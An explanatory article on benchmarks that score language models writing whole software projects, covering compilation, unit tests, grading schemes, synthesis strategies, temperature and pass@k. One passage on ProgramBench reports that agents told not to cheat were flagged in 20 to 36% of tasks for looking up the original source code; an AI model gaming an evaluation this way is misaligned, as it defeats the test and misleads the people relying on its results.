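# Scoring language models on whole-project code generation: compilation, tests, grading unit and sampling

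## What a project-level benchmark contains and how one run works

A project-level benchmark tests whether a language model can write many interdependent classes or files of a software project, rather than a single function. Researchers use such benchmarks to compare models and to track how much of a programmer's work the models can do. Each benchmark pairs a description of the software with a set of automatic tests. The model writes hundreds or thousands of lines of code, and a script runs the tests. The results are a few percentages that show how much of the required code exists, how much of it compiles, and how many tests it passes. Different choices in the benchmark's design can change how the same models rank.

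### Three classes and three tests

Java programmers divide a program into classes. A class bundles some data with the operations on that data, and each operation is a method. (A function does the same job as a method but stands alone, outside any class.) A small maze game might have three classes:

- `Board` stores the maze. Its method `isFree` returns true for a square without a wall, and its method `getExit` returns the exit square.
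- `Player` stores the square where the player stands. Its method `move` shifts the player by one square, but only if `isFree` returns true for the target square.
- `Game` holds a board and a player. Its method `isWon` returns true when the player stands on the exit.

`Player` cannot work without `Board`, and `Game` needs both. Programmers call such a link a dependency.

Before a Java program can run, a compiler translates it into a form the machine can execute and checks that its parts fit together. If `Player` calls a method `isEmpty` on the board, but `Board` only has `isFree`, the compiler rejects the project and no test can run, even if `Board` and `Game` are correct. Python, the language of most coding benchmarks, has no such check in advance, so the same mistake appears only when the running program reaches the faulty line.

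A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a small part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. The maze game could have these:

- The wall test builds a board with one wall and checks that `isFree` returns false there. It involves `Board` alone.
- The move test places a player beside a wall, calls `move` towards the wall and checks that the player has stayed put. It involves `Player` and `Board`.
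- The win test checks that `isWon` returns true for a player on the exit. It involves `Game` and `Board`, and replaces the player with a mock object.

A mock object is a stand-in that returns prepared answers. Here it always returns the exit as the player's square, so a mistake inside `move` cannot spoil a test that is meant for `Game`. (`Player` still has to compile, though.)

Suppose a model writes all three classes correctly, except that its `isFree` always returns true. The project compiles. The wall test fails, and so does the move test, although `Player` is correct. The win test passes. The model scores one out of three if the benchmark counts passed tests, two out of three if it counts correct classes, and zero if it counts only fully working projects.

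### From single functions to whole projects

None of this arises when the model writes one function at a time, which is how the field began. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. The model receives a function's signature (its name and inputs) and a short comment describing its task. Its answer counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. Until then, researchers had mostly scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs were often more similar to the reference than right ones, which is unsurprising because a correct program can be written in many ways. Most later benchmarks also score code by running it.

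HumanEval does not test how pieces of code connect to one another. Its solutions average 11.5 lines. *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that found only about 30% of methods in open-source projects to be independent of the code around them. In the maze game, a HumanEval-style problem could cover `isFree` at most. HumanEval scores have also approached the maximum. Codex, the OpenAI model for which Chen and colleagues built the test, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

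ClassEval extended the task to a whole class. Du and colleagues spent about 500 person-hours on 100 Python classes with 412 methods, about three quarters of which use another method or the stored data of the same class. The model receives the class with its descriptions and method signatures, and writes the rest. Some tests call a single method and check both its return value and its effect on the stored data. Others run several methods in sequence. In one, a vending machine takes a coin, sells a Coke, gets new stock and displays what it holds. Skill at single methods did not reliably predict skill at classes, an early sign that the size of the task can change the ranking of models. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) covers harder classes and newer models such as GPT-5.1.

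However, Du and colleagues limited ClassEval to tasks that fit within a single class, so it doesn't cover dependencies between classes, such as that of `Player` on `Board`. Many benchmarks for whole projects appeared in 2024, but many of them lacked automatic grading. *ProjectEval* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists five, of which only DevBench ran automatic unit tests. The others relied on people using a checklist or on ratings by a language model, or had no grading at all. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) created *JavaBench* to address two imbalances they found among 24 code benchmarks, of which 23 involved Python and 20 covered only single functions or statements.

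The more recent push towards whole programs has another cause, which is that models now solve nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, one of the main benchmarks for repairing existing projects. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that success rates on it rose from 4.4% to 97% by September 2026.

### JavaBench's four games

JavaBench consists of four programming assignments from an entry-level university Java course, set between 2019 and 2022. All four are text-based games. In Pipe Mania, the player lays pipes on a grid to connect a source to a sink. Jeson Mor is a Mongolian board game in which two players race their knights to the central square. In Inertia, the player slides across a board to collect gems and avoid mines. In the multiplayer version of Sokoban used here, players push boxes to marked places. The games suit the benchmark because they rely on object-oriented features, which let classes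 inherit methods from other classes, hide their data from them, or stand in for one another.

| Project | Classes | Methods | Tests | Line coverage | Students | Mean student score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe Mania | 24 | 89 | 55 | 81% | 62 | 95.41 |
| Jeson Mor | 23 | 102 | 49 | 87% | 64 | 91.73 |
| Inertia | 29 | 125 | 222 | 87% | 77 | 90.39 |
| Sokoban | 30 | 73 | 70 | 92% | 79 | 90.96 |
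| All four | 106 | 389 | 396 | 86.75% (mean) | 282 | 90.93 |

Line coverage is the share of code lines that run at least once during the tests. Excluding test code, a project has 1,740 lines on average. More than half of the tests are in Inertia. Some tests use mock objects. For instance, one Sokoban test sets up a mock game state that returns positions for three players and checks that starting a game from it causes an error, since the program should accept at most two.

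The model receives each project as a skeleton in which classes and methods are declared but some method bodies are missing. In Pipe Mania, a class named `CellStack` tracks moves that the player may undo. Its skeleton contains the stored data, three method signatures and a comment describing each method, for example that `getUndoCount` returns the number of undos so far. A TODO marker replaces the missing code. Many classes are already complete. The percentages that Cao and colleagues publish are spaced as they would be if the four projects had 10, 14, 14 and 7 graded classes, so the models appear to write about 45 of the 106 classes. Experienced programmers wrote a reference solution for every project, and the students had to keep assignments and solutions confidential, which lowers the risk that a model saw the answers in training.

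The students supply the human baseline. Cao and colleagues scored their submissions mainly by the share of tests passed, on a scale up to 100, and excluded anyone who withdrew or handed in nothing. Individual scores ran from 20.67 to 100, with a reported overall mean of 90.93. The four project means, weighted by the number of students, give about 92, but the difference is too small to matter for comparisons with models. The high mean is decent evidence that the assignments are doable, because nearly every student would have lost points on a test that contradicted its assignment. It is weaker evidence that students finished their projects, because the score gives credit for partly working code and the mean doesn't show how many students passed every test.

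### One run, from prompt to score

A JavaBench run begins when a script picks an unfinished class and builds a prompt. The prompt tells the model to act as a Java programmer, includes some surrounding code followed by the unfinished class, and asks for the completed class. The designer has to decide how much of the surrounding project to show and whether the model writes the whole class in one pass (holistic synthesis), each method separately (independent synthesis), or the methods one after another with the earlier ones in view (incremental synthesis).

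The model then produces its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce working code once and broken code the next time. The temperature and nucleus sampling settings control this randomness. Cao and colleagues used a low temperature, 0.2, and drew five answers for each prompt.

Next the script assembles a runnable program. It can insert one generated class at a time into the reference solution (class-wise grading), insert all the generated classes that a given test unit involves (test-wise grading), or use the whole generated project as it stands (project-wise grading). In the maze game, a class-wise check of `Player` would run the move test with the generated `Player` and the reference `Board`, while a test-wise check would use the generated versions of both.

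The benchmark then checks, in order, whether the model has filled in every TODO, whether the code compiles, and whether it passes the tests. Code that fails one check also counts as failing all later ones, so the percentage that passes cannot rise from one check to the next.

The run produces a separate outcome for each combination of answer, class or test unit, and project. The script combines the repeated answers into pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and averages over the classes or test units and the projects. The reliability of the final number depends on the tests, which may require something the description doesn't mention or may miss a fault. One run also yields several percentages, and someone has to decide what to conclude when they favour different models.

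### A skeleton or an empty workspace

JavaBench's skeleton fixes the classes, their names and their methods in advance, so every class the model writes has an exact counterpart in the reference solution. Graders can therefore swap classes in and out and trace a failure to a particular one. But *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) argues that a skeleton turns the task into "constrained code infilling", because much of the difficulty of real software lies in deciding on the structure.

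Several newer benchmarks therefore start from an empty workspace. The model usually works as an agent, with tools that let it edit files, run commands and read the results. JavaBench's models return their code without compiling it, but in *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) an agent has up to four hours to write, run and correct its project. The grader then copies the code into a fresh container (a sealed-off software environment), installs the project with the agent's own script and runs tests that the model never sees.

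Swapping doesn't work when the model starts from an empty workspace, because it may write one long file where the original has fifty, leaving no counterpart to replace. Project-wise grading is then the natural choice. The tests also have to call code whose internal layout isn't known in advance. NL2Repo-Bench reuses the original software's test suite, so its requirements document has to specify the expected folders and the names and inputs of every function those tests call. The document averages 18,800 tokens, which makes it closer to a prose skeleton than "empty workspace" suggests. Ding and colleagues instead wrote new tests that use only public interfaces, the parts of a program intended for its users.

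*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a finished program that it can run but not read, plus the user documentation. The agent must write code, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. The tests compare only outward behaviour, such as the text that each program prints.

RealBench falls between the extremes because it supplies requirements and design diagrams but no code. ProjectEval offers the same task at three levels, as a few sentences, a checklist or a skeleton. Its tests imitate a user who clicks through a website or types commands.

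In the table, test pass rate is the share of tests passed, so a project can get partial credit. Under full resolution, a project counts only if it passes every test.

| Benchmark | Year | Language | Tasks | What the model receives | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2021 | Python | 164 functions | Signature and comment | Pass@k |
| ClassEval | 2023 | Python | 100 classes | Class skeleton | Pass@k, by class and by method |
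| JavaBench | 2024 | Java | 4 projects | Project skeleton | Completion, compilation and pass@k, class-wise and test-wise |
| ProjectEval | 2025 | Python | 20 projects | Short prompt, checklist or skeleton | Pass@k on simulated user actions |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 2025 | Python | 104 projects | Requirements document | Average test pass rate |
| RealBench | 2026 | Python | 61 projects | Requirements and design diagrams | Completion, execution and test pass rates |
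| ProgramBench | 2026 | Any (originals mostly Rust, Go, C or C++) | 200 programs | Runnable program and documentation | Full resolution |
| E2E-SWE | 2026 | 11 languages | 186 projects | Specification | Full resolution, pass@1 |

The number of tasks in a benchmark limits how small a difference between models it can measure. JavaBench has four projects, so with one attempt at each, its project-wise score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. In E2E-SWE, one project changes the score by about half a percentage point.

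## Choosing what the model is given and how it writes the code

What the prompt contains and how much code the model writes per request affect each other, and either can change which model scores best.

### How much of the project to show

Code from other classes can supply names that the model needs, but it also makes the prompt longer and the important lines easier to miss. Cao and colleagues compared three context settings:

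- The maximum context is the skeleton of the whole project, cut off after the first 8,192 characters (about 3,000 tokens).
- The minimum context is the unfinished class alone.
- The selected context is the unfinished class plus the method signatures of related classes, without the code inside those methods. A standard Java tool called jdeps finds the related classes by reading compiled code.

Suppose the model has to complete `Player` in the maze game. The minimum context includes nothing from `Board`. The selected context adds the names, inputs and outputs of `isFree` and `getExit`. The maximum context adds the skeletons of `Board` and `Game`, or as much of them as fits.

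Five models from 2023 completed the classes under each setting, one class per answer. Their mean test-wise Pass@1 was 27.40% with the selected context, 26.55% with the maximum and 3.79% with the minimum. Scores fell under the minimum context because fewer projects compiled. Models filled in about 91% of the missing code in all three settings, but the share of test-wise projects that compiled fell from 34.95% with the selected context to 3.80% with the minimum. If the prompt leaves out `Board`, the model may call methods that `Board` doesn't have, and one such call stops the project from compiling.

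Cao and colleagues conclude that signatures alone work best and that too much context does harm. Their evidence that too much context does harm is weak. The cut-off shortened 53.3% of the maximum contexts and removed 42.9% of all their characters, so whether `Board` reached the model could depend on its position in the file. Many "maximum" prompts may have contained less of what the model needed than the selected ones did. The two settings also differ in whether they include the code inside methods. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of more context. A designer could now run the comparison without the cut-off, since every model that Li and colleagues tested has a context window of at least 64,000 tokens.

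The averages also hide large differences between models. The table gives each model's test-wise Pass@1 in per cent, averaged over the four projects. Its last two columns concern the choice of synthesis strategy, discussed below.

| Model | Selected, holistic | Maximum, holistic | Minimum, holistic | Selected, independent | Selected, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.6 | 23.9 | 3.1 | 19.3 | 4.5 |
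| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 33.1 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.8 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 32.2 | 32.6 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 23.9 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 19.7 |
| WizardCoder 15B | 13.2 | 13.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 27.4 | 26.5 | 3.8 | 17.4 | 9.8 |

Four of the five models scored slightly higher with the maximum context than with the selected one. GPT-3.5 scored more than ten points lower, falling from first place to fourth, and its drop alone accounts for the selected context's higher mean. Class-wise grading favours the selected context more clearly, by 70.92% to 64.56%, and four of the five models scored higher with it.

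### Writing a class in one pass or in pieces

In the other comparison, Cao and colleagues kept the selected context and varied how much code the model wrote per request. Holistic synthesis, where the model writes everything in one pass, scored 27.40%. Independent synthesis, where it writes each method alone, scored 17.43%, and incremental synthesis, where it also sees the methods already written, scored 9.84%.

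Part of the loss occurs because each request is another chance to leave something out. If 5% of requests came back unfinished, a class with five methods to fill in would be complete only 77% of the time. Measured completion fell from 91.73% with holistic synthesis to 79.70% with independent and 75.84% with incremental. For WizardCoder on Sokoban, it fell from 80.00% with holistic synthesis to 28.57% with incremental.

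This doesn't explain why incremental synthesis did worse than independent synthesis, since both need the same number of requests and the incremental prompts contain more information. A plausible reason is that an early mistake stays in the prompt and affects the methods that follow. The order of the methods mattered little. Cao and colleagues compared original, reverse and random orders and report a difference of at most about six points for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B.

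That model is also an exception to their finding that holistic synthesis is best for every model. It did better with independent synthesis than with holistic synthesis. With incremental synthesis it ranked first of the five, while GPT-3.5 fell from first to fourth. One faulty class can make many of a project's tests fail, so these scores are noisy and a gap of a few points means little, but GPT-3.5's 30-point fall is harder to explain as noise.

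Du and colleagues had found something different with ClassEval's single Python classes, where, by Cao and colleagues' account, open models did better with independent than with holistic synthesis. Cao and colleagues suggest that the programming language and the size of the task may explain the disagreement. *ClassEval-Pro* makes the language a less likely explanation, because it also uses single Python classes and its results are closer to JavaBench's. It compares five strategies on 300 classes. Its compositional strategy is close to independent synthesis, except that the model also writes the import statements and the class definition separately. Bottom-up generation starts with the methods that depend on no others, and top-down generation starts at the opposite end. The table shows the percentage of classes that passed every test, with one attempt each.

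| Model | Holistic | Incremental | Compositional | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9 | 20.9 | 17.7 | 34.7 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7 | 45.4 | 1.3 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-480B | 45.6 | 37.9 | 13.5 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5 | 38.3 | 7.5 | 35.3 | 38.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 45.1 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 44.5 | 31.5 |

Compositional generation scored lowest for every model, including the three open ones. In one failure, the code that set up the class stored a value as `_session_id`, but a separately written method tried to read `session_id`. JavaBench's skeletons declare the stored data in advance, which makes such mismatches less likely and may explain why independent synthesis lowered scores less on that benchmark.

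No other strategy is reliably best or worst. Bottom-up generation raised GPT-5.1's score by 9.4 points and lowered Kimi-K2's by 13.6. Three annotators examined 100 partly working classes per strategy and traced 53% of the incremental failures to broken links between methods or to missing data, compared with 44% of the holistic failures. This is consistent with the idea that code written step by step has parts that fit together less well. But each sample came from whichever model did best with that strategy, so differences between models may account for some of the gap.

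A benchmark that fixes one strategy for all models measures how well each model performs with that strategy. Kimi-K2 leads GPT-5.1 by 17.2 points with holistic synthesis but trails it by 5.8 with bottom-up generation. If each model uses its own best strategy, Kimi-K2 leads by 7.8 points. This comparison is probably the most useful to someone choosing a model, although picking the best of five results slightly inflates every model's score. Choosing the strategy on a separate set of tasks would avoid this.

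### Whole projects and single files

RealBench examines the same question for whole Python projects. Its package diagrams show how the project's large parts connect, and its class diagrams list classes, methods and their inputs. Li and colleagues had six models write each project in a single pass, file by file, or file by file with retrieval, where the prompt also includes any finished files that the next file will import. They then repeated the experiment without the class diagrams. The table shows mean test pass rates in per cent.

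| Project size (lines) | Projects | One pass | File by file | File by file, retrieval | One pass, no class diagrams | File by file, no class diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 14 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 17 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 20 | 16.4 | 23.9 | 15.9 | 11.3 | 6.1 |
| Over 2,000 | 10 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

With full diagrams, a single pass did best on average for projects of up to 1,000 lines, and file-by-file writing did best for larger ones. On the smallest projects, switching to file-by-file writing lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 43.13% to 17.18% but raised the scores of both Qwen models. Above 1,000 lines, all six models did better file by file. On the largest projects, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gained two points or less, and the other four gained 9 to 12. Three of those four had written less than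 half of the required parts in a single pass. The group of largest projects has only ten projects, and each model tried each of them once.

This seems to contradict JavaBench, where holistic synthesis won on projects averaging 1,740 lines, because "holistic" means different things in the two benchmarks. A JavaBench model writes one class per answer, and the classes average about 66 lines, which is closer to RealBench's file-by-file writing than to its single pass. Read this way, the results mostly agree: a single pass works well while the answer stays short, and a large project is better divided into files or classes than into methods.

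Writing in one pass helps the model keep its names consistent, because everything it has written so far is in its context, but some models leave long answers incomplete. Writing in smaller pieces avoids that problem, but the pieces then have to fit together. A detailed design makes this much easier by giving every piece the same list of names. Without the class diagrams, file-by-file writing lost its advantage on large projects and did much worse than a single pass. The project size at which dividing the work starts to help also depends on how long an answer the model can write reliably, so the 1,000-line threshold for these models, released in 2024 and 2025, may not hold for later ones.

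Retrieval didn't help on average, although it showed the models exactly the files they were about to use. Li and colleagues found that models often merged the retrieved code into the new file, which broke the planned structure. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception on the largest projects, where retrieval raised its score from 15.11% to 21.33%.

Detailed design probably matters, as Li and colleagues conclude from the drop without class diagrams, but part of that drop reflects wrong guesses at names. RealBench's tests call individual functions and classes by name, and the model needs the class diagrams to know those names. JavaBench's minimum context causes much the same problem. These failures are a poor measure of programming skill, because even a skilled programmer couldn't know what someone else had called a function.

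### A specification or a running program

A benchmark that supplies no skeleton must specify what to build in some other way. Each kind of input fixes some decisions and leaves others to the model.

| Input | Benchmark | What the model has to do | What the input settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | JavaBench | Write code that fits existing classes and methods | Division into classes, names, inputs and outputs |
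| Requirements and diagrams | RealBench | Create the files and turn a design into code | Modules, classes, methods and their links |
| Requirements document with all tested functions | NL2Repo-Bench | Plan the internal logic, write many consistent files and package them | Folders, and the names and inputs that the tests use |
| Specification of behaviour | E2E-SWE | Choose the internal structure and build an installable project | All the behaviour that the tests check |
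| Running program and its documentation | ProgramBench | Discover the behaviour, then choose a language and a structure | Nothing about the code, but the program can answer questions about behaviour |

NL2Repo-Bench's requirements document sets the interface through which other programs use the code, much as a skeleton would, but in prose. The model still has to create all the files and make them work together. It also has to follow a long document exactly, which is a separate skill.

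Ding and colleagues wrote E2E-SWE's specifications after the tests and included only what a solution needs to pass them. The median specification is 16,882 characters long, and the median original project has 7,360 lines. The agent starts with all the information it needs and has no existing code to explore, so it can plan early. For 11 of the 13 models, the longest stretch of reasoning typically came within the first 12 turns.

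ProgramBench also requires the agent to find out what the software should do. The documentation lists the available commands, and the agent learns the details by running the original program with different inputs. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer questioning a product manager. Four models that they examined closely spent between 23% and 34% of their actions running the original program. Ding and colleagues object that discovering the requirements can be harder than implementing them, so a low score doesn't show which of these the model failed at. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure coding alone, but working out unstated requirements is a large part of many programming jobs, and a full specification removes it from the test.

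A model that starts with an empty workspace can choose its own design, but its score doesn't directly measure whether that design is good. Among the ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests, 60% consisted of one to three code files. Their median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Such a program may be hard for a person to maintain, but it loses points only if its structure causes incorrect behaviour.

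Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 22.6% of the tasks in E2E-SWE, 8.7% in NL2Repo-Bench and none in ProgramBench. The input can't account for the whole difference, because a ProgramBench task has a median of 770 tests, compared with 38 for E2E-SWE, and failing one test fails the task. Ding and colleagues ran the same 13 models with the same tools on E2E-SWE and NL2Repo-Bench, and the rankings differed. GPT-5.6 Sol came third on E2E-SWE with 61.2% and last on NL2Repo-Bench with 7.7%. Most NL2Repo-Bench scores are within a few tasks of one another, so coming last means little, but it is notable that the model lost its clear lead over most of the other models. Ding and colleagues suspect that the cause is unclear requirements and overly strict tests.

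### Letting the model run its own code

JavaBench gave models no feedback from the compiler. With the selected context and holistic synthesis, they fell 73 points short of a perfect test-wise score, and they lost 65 of those points because code was missing or didn't compile. Typical mistakes were reading another class's private data and creating an object from an abstract class. A compiler reports the line where such an error occurs, so an agent that could compile its code could often fix these mistakes within a turn or two. Letting the agent compile therefore tests less whether a model gets the details right the first time and more whether it can find and fix its mistakes, which is closer to how programmers work.

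*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much organised testing helps agents that rebuild parts of existing libraries in another programming language. The agents work from descriptions of the functions and four examples with correct outputs. In one experiment, DeepSeek V3.1 rebuilt parts of Python libraries in JavaScript. A second agent then invented new inputs, ran the original library to get the correct outputs, and sent any mismatches back for repair. The share of tasks solved rose from 26.08% without this testing to 36.15% after one round and 42.88% after two. With a different scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), the share rose from 43.76% to 45.67% and then 52.06%. The first gain with that scaffold is within the margin of error, but the total gain is clear with both scaffolds.

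These figures show the value of requiring an agent to test its code. They don't show the value of letting it run code, since the coding agent had a terminal from the start. The figures also depend on having an original library that gives the right output for any input. Someone building new software has no such library, and a model that writes its own tests may build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code.

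A model working as an agent also chooses its own synthesis strategy. In ProgramBench, GPT-5.4 usually wrote nearly all its code in one turn and used a median of 17 commands per task. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built its programs gradually, using a median of 868 commands. More activity doesn't guarantee a better result. On E2E-SWE, Claude Opus 4.6 took more than three times as many turns as GPT-5.6 Sol and solved far fewer tasks.

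Agents can also fail for reasons that have little to do with programming. In 84.5% of NL2Repo-Bench tasks, GPT-5 never declared the job finished, often because it stopped with a question about whether to continue and no user was there to answer. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged three of them for cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so the rates are rough, but they were high enough that Yang and colleagues run ProgramBench without internet access. E2E-SWE also runs without it.

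The scaffold can matter as much as the model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the two scaffolds ran the same model on the same tasks, and their scores differed by nearly 18 points before any organised testing. On NL2Repo-Bench, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% with three scaffolds. A designer can't assume that the choice of scaffold won't affect the score, and two published agent scores are comparable only if the scaffold, the time limit and the internet access were the same.

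## Setting temperature, nucleus sampling and the number of attempts

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so a benchmark designer has to decide how much randomness to allow, how many attempts to collect for each task, and how to combine the results of several attempts into one score.

### How a model picks the next token

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. The temperature, written T, divides the scores before the conversion. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

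`exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + ...)`

where the sum in the denominator covers all possible tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and then rescaling them so that they add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens even likelier, and temperatures above 1 even out the differences.

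Suppose a model writing `isFree` for the maze game has four possible next tokens, A to D, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. At temperature 0.2, the power is 5. The fifth power of 0.50 is 0.03125, and the fifth powers of all four probabilities add up to 0.03376, so the new probability of A is 0.03125 / 0.03376, or about 0.93. The table shows the probabilities in per cent at several temperatures.

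| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 37.9 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 55.4 | 29.2 | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 75.1 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 92.6 | 7.2 | 0.2 | under 0.01 |

These differences compound over a long answer. If writing a class involved ten choices like this one, the model would pick A all ten times in 46% of its answers at temperature 0.2, but in 0.3% at temperature 0.8.

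Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, removes the least likely tokens. The software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With a top-p of 0.9 and the original probabilities, A and B together reach only 0.80, and adding C brings the sum to 0.95. The software therefore drops D and rescales the other three to 52.6%, 31.6% and 15.8%. A real model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point, and choosing one of those can stop a whole project from compiling.

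The two settings interact. Software commonly applies the temperature first. At temperature 0.2, A alone has a probability of 0.926, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps only A and leaves no randomness at this step. A top-p of 0.95 also keeps B, which the model picks about 7% of the time. Repeating an experiment therefore requires both values.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is what sampling approaches as the temperature falls towards zero. In principle it gives the same answer every time, but tiny rounding differences on parallel hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ. Greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee the most probable program, because the most likely first token may lead to unlikely continuations.

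### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimated it by making n attempts at each task, where n is larger than k, counting the c correct attempts, and calculating what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one correct attempt. Making exactly k attempts and checking whether any succeeded is simpler, but the result depends heavily on luck.

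There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n. Since n − c attempts failed, C(n − c, k) of these groups contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

and the benchmark averages it over all tasks. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

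The plug-in formula is a shortcut that uses the measured success rate of 2/10 to get 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.67. This is equivalent to drawing five times from the ten attempts with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice, and five draws include only about 4.1 different attempts on average.

The estimate of 0.67 is correct for a model that truly succeeds 20% of the time, but the true rate is unknown, and a better or worse model could also have produced two successes in ten. To compare the two formulas fairly, we can fix the true rate at 20%, imagine repeating the ten attempts many times, and average each formula's estimates.

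| Correct attempts out of 10 | How often this happens | Estimate from groups | Plug-in formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 1.00 | 0.97 or more |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.59 |

For any success rate p between 0 and 1 and any k above 1, the estimate from groups is right on average, while the plug-in formula is too low on average. A group of k independent attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, and the estimate averages over all the groups, so its average is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k however large n is. The error of the plug-in formula shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory could make its model look better just by collecting more attempts. Chen and colleagues found that some of the error remained even when n was more than five times k.

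"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" used 200 attempts per problem and values of k up to 100. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, which causes numerical trouble, so the paper's script multiplies a series of small factors instead. In the example above, the chance of drawing only failures is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10), or 0.22, so the chance of drawing at least one success is again 0.78.

JavaBench uses n = 5 and reports k = 1 and k = 5. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, so Pass@1 is the fraction of the five attempts that succeeded. For k = 5, the only possible group is all five attempts, so a class scores 1 if any attempt succeeded, whether one or all five, and 0 otherwise.

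The pass@5 estimate is still right on average, but it is noisy. For a task with a true success rate of 20%, the estimate's standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 0.47 with five attempts and 0.29 with ten. A designer reporting pass@5 should therefore collect more than five attempts per task if the budget allows.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues compare this to an oracle that knows the unit tests. Codex-S, a version of their model with extra training on standalone functions, produced at least one correct answer among 100 for 77.5% of the HumanEval problems. When they instead selected the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, without running the tests, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems. A high pass@100 is therefore much more useful to a programmer who has a good test suite than to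 one who would have to read 100 programs.

### Why the best temperature depends on the number of attempts

A model that gets only one attempt should usually stay close to its most probable output. Varying the output helps when there are many attempts, because repeating the same mistake gains nothing.

The four tokens from before illustrate this. Suppose that A leads to working code in 70% of tasks and B does in the other 30%, while the model always gives them the same probabilities. The expected scores in per cent are:

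| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67.0 | 79.4 |
| 0.8 | 47.5 | 93.4 |

At the lower temperature, the model nearly always picks A, so it does well on the first group of tasks but often fails all five attempts on the second. At the higher temperature, it picks B often enough to solve most tasks in both groups within five attempts.

Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that, for a Codex model with 679 million parameters, a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. They used a top-p of 0.95 throughout.

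However, their problems were short functions, and a model sampling at a high temperature has many more chances to make a mistake in a whole class or project. Suppose the program in the example also contains nine choices where only A works. An attempt would get all nine right about 50% of the time at temperature 0.2, but only 0.5% of the time at 0.8. The lower temperature would then be better for five attempts as well.

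*Self-Decomposing Diffusion for Code Generation* (Shao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements on longer code. It tests diffusion language models, which start from blanks and can fill in several tokens at once, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. It uses a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and draws five answers at 0.4 for pass@5. The table shows the results in per cent for two such models, each with seven billion parameters, before any further training. KodCode here consists of 240 Python programs with several functions or classes. In HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, the model has to solve one problem and then use that solution in a harder one. For ClassEval and ClassEval-Pro, the score is the percentage of classes that passed all their tests.

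| Benchmark | Dream-Coder, pass@1 | DiffuCoder, pass@1 | Dream-Coder, pass@5 | DiffuCoder, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KodCode | 12.5 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| ClassEval | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| ClassEval-Pro | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| HumanEval Pro | 40.2 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 28.0 |
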